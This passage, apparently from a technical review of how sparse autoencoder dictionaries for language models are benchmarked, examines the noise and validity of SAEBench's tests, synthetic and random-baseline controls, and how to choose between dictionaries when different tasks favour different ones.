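Researchers use the scores from these tests to choose between dictionaries and to argue that one SAE design is better than another. This works only if the scores depend more on the dictionary than on chance, and if better dictionaries get higher scores. So rerunning a test on the same dictionary should give about the same score. Scores shouldn't fall as an SAE trains, since training is supposed to improve the dictionary. And where the true features are known, dictionaries that recover them better should score higher.

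In May 2026 Chanin applied these checks to six of SAEBench's tests: the original sparse probing test, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and autointerp. In autointerp, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. He left out the absorption test, which diagnoses one fault, and the unlearning test, which needs chat models.

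### Rerunning a test on the same dictionary

Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Only the random seed changed, so any spread in the scores is noise from the test itself. Here are some of the results:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Variation (deviation ÷ average) | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
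| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The percentages make TPP look worse than it is. Its standard deviation with 50 latents is about the same as that of SCR with 500, but its average is much lower. When choosing between two dictionaries, the important comparison is between the noise and the gap in their scores.

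The last column makes that comparison possible. If each dictionary gets one run and the test has standard deviation $s$, the difference between the two scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is itself an estimate from five runs, the right multiplier comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

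Two equally good dictionaries would differ by more than this only about 5% of the time.

Suppose dictionary A scores 0.09 on TPP with 50 latents and dictionary B scores 0.15. The gap of 0.06 could easily be noise, even though B's score is two-thirds higher, because the minimum reliable difference between single runs is 3.93 × 0.021 = 0.083. Averaging several runs of each dictionary lowers this threshold. With $S$ runs each, it becomes $t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$, which for five runs is 1.46 × 0.021 = 0.031. (The paper rounds the multiplier for five runs to 1.0, which is lower than its own formula gives.) If the five-run averages still differ by 0.06, B's lead is unlikely to be noise. On sae-probes with five latents, a single run of each dictionary would be enough to establish a gap of 0.06.

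These thresholds are rules of thumb, because the noise varied across the four SAEs that Chanin checked, usually by no more than a factor of about two. They also account only for noise in the test. Two SAEs trained in the same way from different starting weights will differ too, so a reliable difference between two dictionaries doesn't establish that one design is better than the other.

### Telling similar dictionaries apart

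To include that second source of noise, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. The versions differed only in a setting that controls how many nested dictionary sizes each training step uses. He saved checkpoints along the way and split the variance of every score into three parts: differences between versions ($V_{\text{version}}$), between training runs of the same version ($V_{\text{run}}$), and between checkpoints of the same run ($V_{\text{checkpoint}}$). The share due to the version is

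$$\frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

When he simulated pure-noise scores, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. On the real SAEs, it exceeded 0.20 for only 7 of SAEBench's 34 measures. Three of those seven measure reconstruction, and another is the fraction of latents that ever fire. The only task scores above 0.20 were sae-probes with one latent (0.27) and with five (0.25), and RAVEL's Disentangle score (0.25). Even for these, about three quarters of the variance was unrelated to the version.

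For SCR with 10 latents, the share was 0.09, and each of the three sets of training runs had a different winner. Chanin notes that random scores would produce three different winners 38% of the time, so the disagreement adds little to the evidence. It does illustrate how a researcher who trains each version once could publish a winner that another set of runs might not reproduce.

The other 27 measures may have failed for reasons other than flaws in the tests. The four versions were very similar and may have been equally good for, say, removing gender from biographies, in which case a score that separated them would be wrong. The calculation also counts real improvement between checkpoints as noise, which lowers the share for any measure that rises during training. The result is better evidence of how useful SAEBench is for small design decisions than of how many of its tests are broken.

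The tests more clearly separated four SAEs that Chanin had made deliberately different. The spread between these SAEs was five to seven times the checkpoint noise for sae-probes, 3.5 to 3.9 times for SCR with up to 20 latents, and 14 times for squared reconstruction error.

### Scores during training

Those four SAEs were two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka dictionaries, with 50 or 100 latents active per token. Chanin trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and tested it at 28 points during training. Probing, autointerp and RAVEL's Disentangle score all rose with training. TPP scores measured by ablating 10 or fewer latents also rose, but those measured by ablating 50 or more fell for all four SAEs.

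SCR with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens that these slopes cover, the steeper one is a drop of about 0.09, three times the minimum reliable difference. Someone relying on this score would conclude that most of the training had made the dictionary worse.

Chanin treats the decline as a clear sign of a bad metric, and says it would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. That implication is too strong for SCR with 10 latents. He excluded the untrained starting point when calculating the slopes, and in his separate experiment a random SAE scored about zero on this test, while a trained one scored 0.21. So the score apparently rises a lot early in training and then slips.

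The check also assumes that more training always produces a better dictionary. If absorption got worse late in training, for example, a falling SCR score might be correct. The audit doesn't cover absorption, so it can't rule this out. Synthetic data avoids the problem because the experimenter knows how good each dictionary is.

### Activations built from known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaces the language model with a program that generates activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a random vector of length 1 in a 768-dimensional space.

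1. It draws at random which features fire. The most common has a probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005, and some features tend to fire together.
2. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each parent has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
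3. It gives each firing feature a random strength, averaging between 4 and 5. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant.

About 34 features fire at a time. In a two-dimensional version, "animal" might be the direction $(1, 0)$ and "dog" the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. If they fire with strengths 5 and 4, the activation is $(5 + 2.4,\; 3.2) = (7.4,\; 3.2)$. The SAE receives only these two numbers, but the experimenter knows which features produced them.

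The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, since SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score its recovery of the features in two main ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \left| d_j \cdot f_{\pi(j)} \right|$$

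Here $L$ is the number of latents, $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, $f_{\pi(j)}$ is the direction of its partner, and both directions have length 1. The other score measures whether the latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector of the feature it most resembles and averages the F1 scores. Suppose a latent points exactly along the "dog" direction but fires on only 60 of 100 activations containing "dog", with no false alarms. It contributes the maximum of 1 to the MCC, which compares only directions, but its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75.

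The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar gap on language models, but the absence of real features can't explain the gap here.

The benchmark also showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering the underlying features poorly. A matching pursuit SAE, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor MCC and F1. When the experimenters packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved further while its MCC and F1 fell. It apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

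Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test, arguing that a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. SAEs assume that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, and the program guarantees that this is true. A design that succeeds under these conditions could still fail on a language model, because a real network may represent some concepts with curves or planes rather than single directions. Its features may also depend on one another in ways that nobody has thought to simulate, and nobody knows the right number of features or amount of overlap to use.

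Treating success on the synthetic benchmark as necessary assumes that the synthetic data is no harder than real activations. A network might arrange its features in a way that makes them easier to recover than features in random directions, so a design could fail the benchmark and still work on the network. The benchmark does reproduce patterns seen in language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well on tasks despite poor reconstruction, which is somewhat reassuring.

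### Comparing task scores with true quality

For the third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. He then built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether at least one of two features is. He couldn't include RAVEL, which needs a language model to edit, or autointerp, which needs text to describe.

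He ranked the 35 SAEs by task score and by MCC and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed. The columns give the number of latents a probe could use or, for TPP and SCR, the number ablated.

| Test | 1 (probes) or 10 (ablation) | 4 or 100 | 16 or 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
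| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores tracked true quality fairly well but saturated near the maximum. When probes used 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single features with an accuracy above 0.99, even though the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with 10 latents was unrelated to MCC. As a control, Chanin ran the test on rare features that he expected SAEs of this size to miss, and the correlation was higher for those features (+0.42). He suspects that TPP depends on how an SAE mixes common and rare features, not directly on its quality.

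With 500 latents ablated, the better dictionaries scored lower on SCR. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true directions and true activation values, and with 10 latents ablated it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A plausible explanation is that a perfect dictionary holds the unwanted attribute in one latent, or in two when the attribute combines two features. Each further ablation removes something else, and 500 latents is 12% of the dictionary. A worse dictionary spreads the attribute over many latents, so more of the 500 ablations help remove it. If so, ablating a fixed number of latents penalizes dictionaries for concentrating an attribute in a few latents, which SCR is supposed to reward.

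Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP. The evidence is strongest against SCR with 50 or more latents and TPP with 10. SCR's correlation with 10 latents is +0.65, about as good as sparse probing's. It remained positive with 20 latents, the number Karvonen and colleagues preferred. On three altered versions of the generator, SCR's correlation with 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. He considers this range too wide to be explained by sampling noise, but each of these correlations comes from only five trained SAEs and one random set of tasks.

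### Damaging a dictionary on purpose

A test should also detect when a dictionary has been ruined. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and made two damaged copies. In one, he shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but added another latent's direction. In the other, he randomized all the weights and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same.

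| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and autointerp use only the latents' activation values, so they can't detect a shuffled decoder. An SAE with a shuffled decoder would still work well as a detector but would be useless for steering. SCR and TPP did detect the shuffling, which complicates the advice to drop them. Among the task scores in the audit, only RAVEL's Disentangle score both separated the similar Matryoshka SAEs and detected the shuffled decoder, but it's one of the two tests that nobody could check against known features.

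The SAE with random weights scored well below the trained one on nearly every test. But its probing accuracy was about 0.74, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Someone who saw only that number might mistake the random SAE for a weak but real dictionary.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues used a more demanding control. In their synthetic experiment, three of four SAE designs had found under 10% of the known features despite respectable reconstruction. To see whether tests on real activations would notice a similar failure, they trained SAEs with one part held at random values:

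- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

They included the soft-frozen version because they had noticed that an ordinary SAE achieves most of its reconstruction quality early in training. After 5% of training, most of one SAE's decoder directions had barely moved, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

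These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL, Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

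Autointerp scores were also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, comparing 0.69 with 0.72 on probing and 0.73 with 0.72 on causal editing, their name for the RAVEL test. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder nearly matched it on one-latent probing but did much worse on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

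The significance tests also show more benefit from training than the word "match" suggests. Across two models, three layers, and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better than a frozen one in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three training runs per SAE, the tests may have missed real differences in some of the other comparisons. At two of the three layers, even the trained SAEs had Disentangle scores of only 0.51–0.53, barely above the do-nothing score of 0.5, so a random dictionary that matches them there is also barely better than doing nothing.

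How random the soft-frozen decoder is matters most, since it had the best RAVEL score. A direction that stays at a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$, so the latent can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. With 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best match to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. That is true, but 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a chosen feature, RAVEL fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-latent probing from 0.659 to 0.637. These dictionaries had still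 learned something, but the tests were not very sensitive to how much.

The frozen decoder is a cleaner control for directions, but it isn't a completely random dictionary either. Its encoder is trained, and probing uses only the encoder. The version in the table also draws its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they already tend towards the dimensions in which activations vary most. The frozen encoder is the better control for probing. Its accuracy with one latent was 0.638, against 0.721 for the trained SAE, so it kept roughly 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance, and the test then selects those.

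They also answer an objection to the approach, that SAEs may represent a concept with a group of latents even if no single latent matches it. If so, the gap between the trained and frozen SAEs should widen when the probe can use five latents. It widened in some cases, but the best frozen SAE still came within 3–8% of the trained one. They add that people usually label and steer with individual latents, so features spread over groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs.

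Their synthetic result may depend partly on how they trained the SAEs. They repeated it on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again recovered the features best and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka SAEs the best of their five designs on the same data, after adjusting the training to suit it. These two didn't test plain TopK, and the two teams scored recovery differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But neither study is enough to conclude that a particular design can't recover features.

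### SAEs trained on random networks

An experimenter can also randomise the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on three kinds of random versions of those models. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

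They also needed a case where autointerp should fail, so they used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. Nothing in the activations could then consistently correspond to a word.

For each SAE, 100 latents were scored by giving a language model each latent's description and asking whether highlighted tokens activate that latent. The control scored near chance. Scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the trained versions of the smallest models had a clearer lead. Reconstruction was also mostly similar for the random and trained models.

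A random network can produce latents that are easy to describe because it transforms every input in the same way. If the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of the same number of directions with the same strengths. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already present in language in this way, or make it sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

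The latents themselves did differ. For each latent, the experimenters measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low, so most latents were probably detecting one or a few particular tokens. Such latents are easy to describe, which earns them good autointerp scores.

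Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite two studies that found a difference. Bricken and colleagues could tell trained from random one-layer models using autointerp, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues didn't run probing, concept removal or RAVEL, so their result can't be extended to those tests. RAVEL could hardly be run on a random network, because it requires a model that can correctly answer questions such as where Paris is.

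### What a pass is worth

A test result is evidence for correct features only to the extent that dictionaries without correct features would get a different result. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{incorrect} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{incorrect})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}$$

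Suppose that, before testing, a dictionary has a 50% chance of being correct, and that a correct one would pass 90% of the time. If incorrect dictionaries pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the dictionary is correct to 90%. If they pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to 53%. Testing random dictionaries gives an estimate of how often one kind of incorrect dictionary passes.

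The gap between a trained dictionary's score and a random one's is more informative than either score alone. In one-latent probing, a trained SAE's accuracy of 0.72 is weak evidence that training found something, because an SAE with a frozen decoder gets 0.69. A trained SAE's SCR of 0.21 is better evidence, because a fully random SAE scored zero, but it doesn't show that what training found is correct. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new SAE design and comparing the gap on each test separately. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

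With the random networks, by contrast, the SAE itself was properly trained and may have described the network's activations correctly. But its high autointerp score can't support the claim that the latents reflect something the network learned.

A good score still matters to someone who only wants to perform the task, even if the dictionary is partly random. Partly random dictionaries don't save a meaningful amount of compute, however, because Korznikov and colleagues still had to train their encoders or decoders, which took about 12 GPU hours each. A practical user may also be right to prefer a dictionary that does badly on the third check. If ablating ten latents removes more bias with a trained SAE than with the perfect dictionary, the trained SAE is better for that procedure, even though its features are less accurate. Noise still matters to this user, because a dictionary that scores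 higher by less than the minimum reliable difference may do no better on the next run.

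## Whether different tasks pick the same dictionary, and what follows if they do not

The choice of task would hardly matter if one dictionary came first on every task. But if different tasks favour different dictionaries, then even with reliable scores, calling one "good for downstream tasks" means little until somebody names the tasks and decides how much each one matters.

### SAEBench as a whole

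Karvonen and colleagues ran the same set of measures on the same SAEs, so SAEBench is a good place to look for agreement. It has eight measures in four groups:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered |
| Interpretability | Autointerp |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing, absorption |
| Disentanglement (whether separate concepts have separate latents) | SCR, TPP, RAVEL, unlearning |

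They trained more than 200 SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the scores can't come from the training data.

The SAEs came in seven designs, most of which differ in how they keep latents inactive. Two are the basic ReLU and TopK SAEs. P-annealing SAEs gradually change the ReLU SAE's penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of active latents per token, so a complicated token can use more. Matryoshka SAEs are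 BatchTopK SAEs with a different loss.

Among the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK reconstructed best when L0 was below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, all but P-annealing and ReLU reconstructed about equally well. The order was different on the other measures. With an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. It led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR.

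Other designs also ranked differently on different metrics. P-annealing had consistently less absorption than Gated, although Gated reconstructed better. ReLU came last on reconstruction, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, yet large ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200 had the best one-latent probing scores. The probing scores were close together, so that result may be partly noise, but the reversals on absorption and SCR are too large to dismiss as noise.

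The order also depends on the language model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no such lead on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. If they are right, the Pythia-160M result is not evidence about which design removes concepts best.

### How Matryoshka SAEs work

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced this design in December 2024 and named it after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct each activation with its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also has to do it with smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. If $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes, the reconstruction loss is

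$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_D - \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

With sizes of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, for example, the first 1,000 latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and so must the first 4,000 and the full 16,000. A latent among the first 1,000 is therefore more useful if it represents something general.

This discourages absorption. Take the earlier example of the token "short", and let $(1, 0)$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $(0, 1)$ the direction for everything else about the word. The activation is $(1, 1)$. Suppose the small dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent and the full dictionary adds one for "short":

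| | Small dictionary's reconstruction | Its squared error | Full dictionary's squared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents fire | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Short" absorbs "starts with S" | $(0, 0)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE's loss counts only the full dictionary's error, which is zero with or without absorption, and absorption lets the SAE use one fewer latent. In the Matryoshka SAE, absorption adds 1 to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if the SAE can use the spare latent to reduce the error elsewhere by more than 1.

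The same loss explains the slightly worse reconstruction. Ordinary training minimises only the full dictionary's error, while Matryoshka training trades that error off against the errors of the smaller dictionaries. If both kinds of training found the best possible solution, the Matryoshka SAE's full reconstruction could at best be as good as the ordinary SAE's.

Karvonen and colleagues think nesting also explains why Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoid the decline in absorption and SCR scores that other designs show as dictionaries grow. Between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, their absorption got only slightly worse and their SCR generally improved. This explanation is plausible, since the early latents have to stay general however large the dictionary gets. But ReLU SAEs, which have no nesting, also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. That doesn't refute the explanation, because ReLU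 SAEs started from the lowest scores and had the most room to improve, but it does show that SCR can improve with size without nesting.

Smith and colleagues, who were otherwise pessimistic about SAEs, called this design an optimistic sign. They recommend starting from a known defect, proposing a cause, and testing whether a change fixes the defect. Under that approach, the lower absorption matters more than how often the design ranks first.

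### The best sparsity and size for each task

Someone who has settled on a design still has to choose an L0 and a dictionary size. The best choices again depend on the task:

| Measure | L0 that tends to do best | Usual effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High | Better |
| Autointerp | Low | Better |
| Sparse probing | Moderate | Little difference |
| Absorption | High | Worse |
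| SCR | Moderate | Worse, except for Matryoshka |
| TPP | High, even above 400 | Worse |

The best size also depends on the metric for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which go up to a million latents. Larger dictionaries scored better on loss recovered and autointerp but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. The best layer varied by task too, as probing did better at later layers but unlearning did not.

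Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise, which is sensible advice for somebody publishing one dictionary for many users. But someone who can train their own SAE for a single task has no reason to accept the compromise. They might do better with an L0 above 400 if they want to edit facts, or might prefer one well below 100 if they want to read individual latents.

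The disagreement between SCR and TPP is harder to justify, because Karvonen and colleagues designed both tests to measure completeness and isolation. Even so, the dictionaries that score best on TPP have a much higher L0 than those that score best on SCR. Two tasks can reasonably reward different dictionaries because people want different things, but here the disagreement may mean that at least one test doesn't measure what its designers intended. Chanin's audit gives independent reasons to suspect both.

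### Training for the model's predictions

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found similar disagreements after changing only the training. End-to-end training also runs the language model on the SAE's reconstructions and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. This takes several times as much compute, so Karvonen used it only for a short final stage, with the loss

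$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions from the rebuilt activation are from its original ones. Karvonen recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch. If the squared error is 200 and the divergence is 0.4, then $\alpha$ is 500, each term contributes 100, and the total stays at 200. A sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training therefore keeps roughly the same influence.

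This final stage removed 20–50% of the prediction loss that SAE reconstructions add. By the usual proxy measure, it is a clear improvement. The task scores moved in both directions:

| SAE finetuned this way | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
| TopK | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |

The changes were smaller and less consistent for TopK. But for both designs, RAVEL and SCR scores moved in opposite directions, even though SAEBench treats both as tests of disentanglement. A researcher who had tested ReLU SAEs only on RAVEL would have recommended the finetuning, even though it lowered their SCR scores.

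Karvonen also trained SAEs end-to-end from the start. They preserved the model's predictions about as well as the finetuned SAEs but scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. One possible cause is that end-to-end training can't shuffle tokens from different texts together, so each batch contains many related activations. Larger batches should reduce this problem, but the scores hardly changed when he used them for finetuning. He didn't repeat the check for full end-to-end training.

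He also suggests that these SAEs may be more faithful to the model's computations, which may be more entangled than the concepts people choose for tests. If so, the lower scores would be correct for someone who wants to edit one fact at a time but misleading for someone who wants to know how the model works.

### Interpretability and steering

People often assume that a latent with a clear description will be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether this holds across whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They calculated an autointerp score from 1,000 latents of each SAE and an AxBench steering score from 100 of those. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which without ties is

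$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the coefficient was 0.298, so the SAE with the more interpretable latents was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of this agreement may come from sparsity affecting both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with the same target L0, the coefficient averaged 0.165, with a confidence interval that included zero. It was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. The negative values could easily be due to chance, since there were only 15 SAEs at each level. But the trend suggests autointerp predicts steering performance better among sparse dictionaries than dense ones.

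Wang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among the latents that steer best. They selected these latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, which raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. But the coefficient behind the claim, −0.07, measures the association between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain from the selection, not its steering score afterwards.

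Suppose selection raises the steering score of a more interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.36 and that of a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.20. The less interpretable SAE has the larger relative gain, 100% against 80%, but still steers worse. So interpretability can have almost no correlation with the gain and still correlate positively with the final score. The evidence for the weak overall correlation is stronger, and that correlation alone makes autointerp a poor substitute for a steering test.

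### Turning several scores into one choice

A single task with a fixed score ranks all dictionaries, apart from ties. With several tasks, one dictionary clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. This comparison, called Pareto dominance, gives a partial order, so some pairs may have no winner.

Here is an invented example, with higher scores being better on both tasks:

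| Dictionary | Probing | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.45 |

B beats C outright. Neither A nor B beats the other, because A is better for probing and B for removal. Someone who wants a single score could give probing a weight of $w$ and removal a weight of $1 - w$. A then has the higher total if

$$0.90w + 0.30(1-w) > 0.80w + 0.50(1-w)$$

which simplifies to $0.10w > 0.20(1-w)$, or $w > 2/3$. So A beats B only if probing has more than two thirds of the weight. A similar calculation shows that A beats C when $w$ is above 1/2. The full ranking is:

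| Weight on probing | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | B, C, A |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | B, A, C |
| Above 2/3 | A, B, C |

No choice of weights puts C first, so a partial order can still rule out dictionaries, provided the gaps between their scores are larger than the noise in the tests. The published SAEBench rankings come close to a real example. At an L0 between 40 and 100, Matryoshka beat P-annealing on reconstruction and on the five measures where Matryoshka ranked first. Matryoshka is therefore preferable on those six measures however they are weighted, though P-annealing could still be better on autointerp and unlearning.

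The result of weighting scores equally depends on the scale of each score, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. In the example, they give B a total of 0.65 and A a total of 0.60. If the removal test had used a scale half as wide, A would score 0.15 on it and B 0.25, and the two would tie at 0.525. SAEBench has this problem too, since a perfect SCR score is 1 while a perfect TPP score is nearer 0.45. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine their measures for this reason, and because users have different priorities and some measures are noisier than others.

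Counting wins avoids the problem of units but not the problem of weights. Half of SAEBench's measures test disentanglement, so a design that is good at it can collect many wins. A suite with four reconstruction measures and one disentanglement measure could have made BatchTopK the overall winner. Counting can also go round in a circle:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | D | E | F |
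| Middle | E | F | D |
| Worst | F | D | E |

Dictionary D beats dictionary E on two of the three tasks, E beats F on two, and F beats D on two. Comparing dictionaries by which one is better on most tasks therefore doesn't always produce a ranking.

A user can sometimes avoid weighting the tasks by setting a minimum score for each. If a job needs at least 0.70 on probing and 0.40 on removal, B and C qualify and A doesn't, however high its probing score. C is then adequate if B's lead of 0.05 on each task doesn't matter for the job.

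### Choosing weights by purpose

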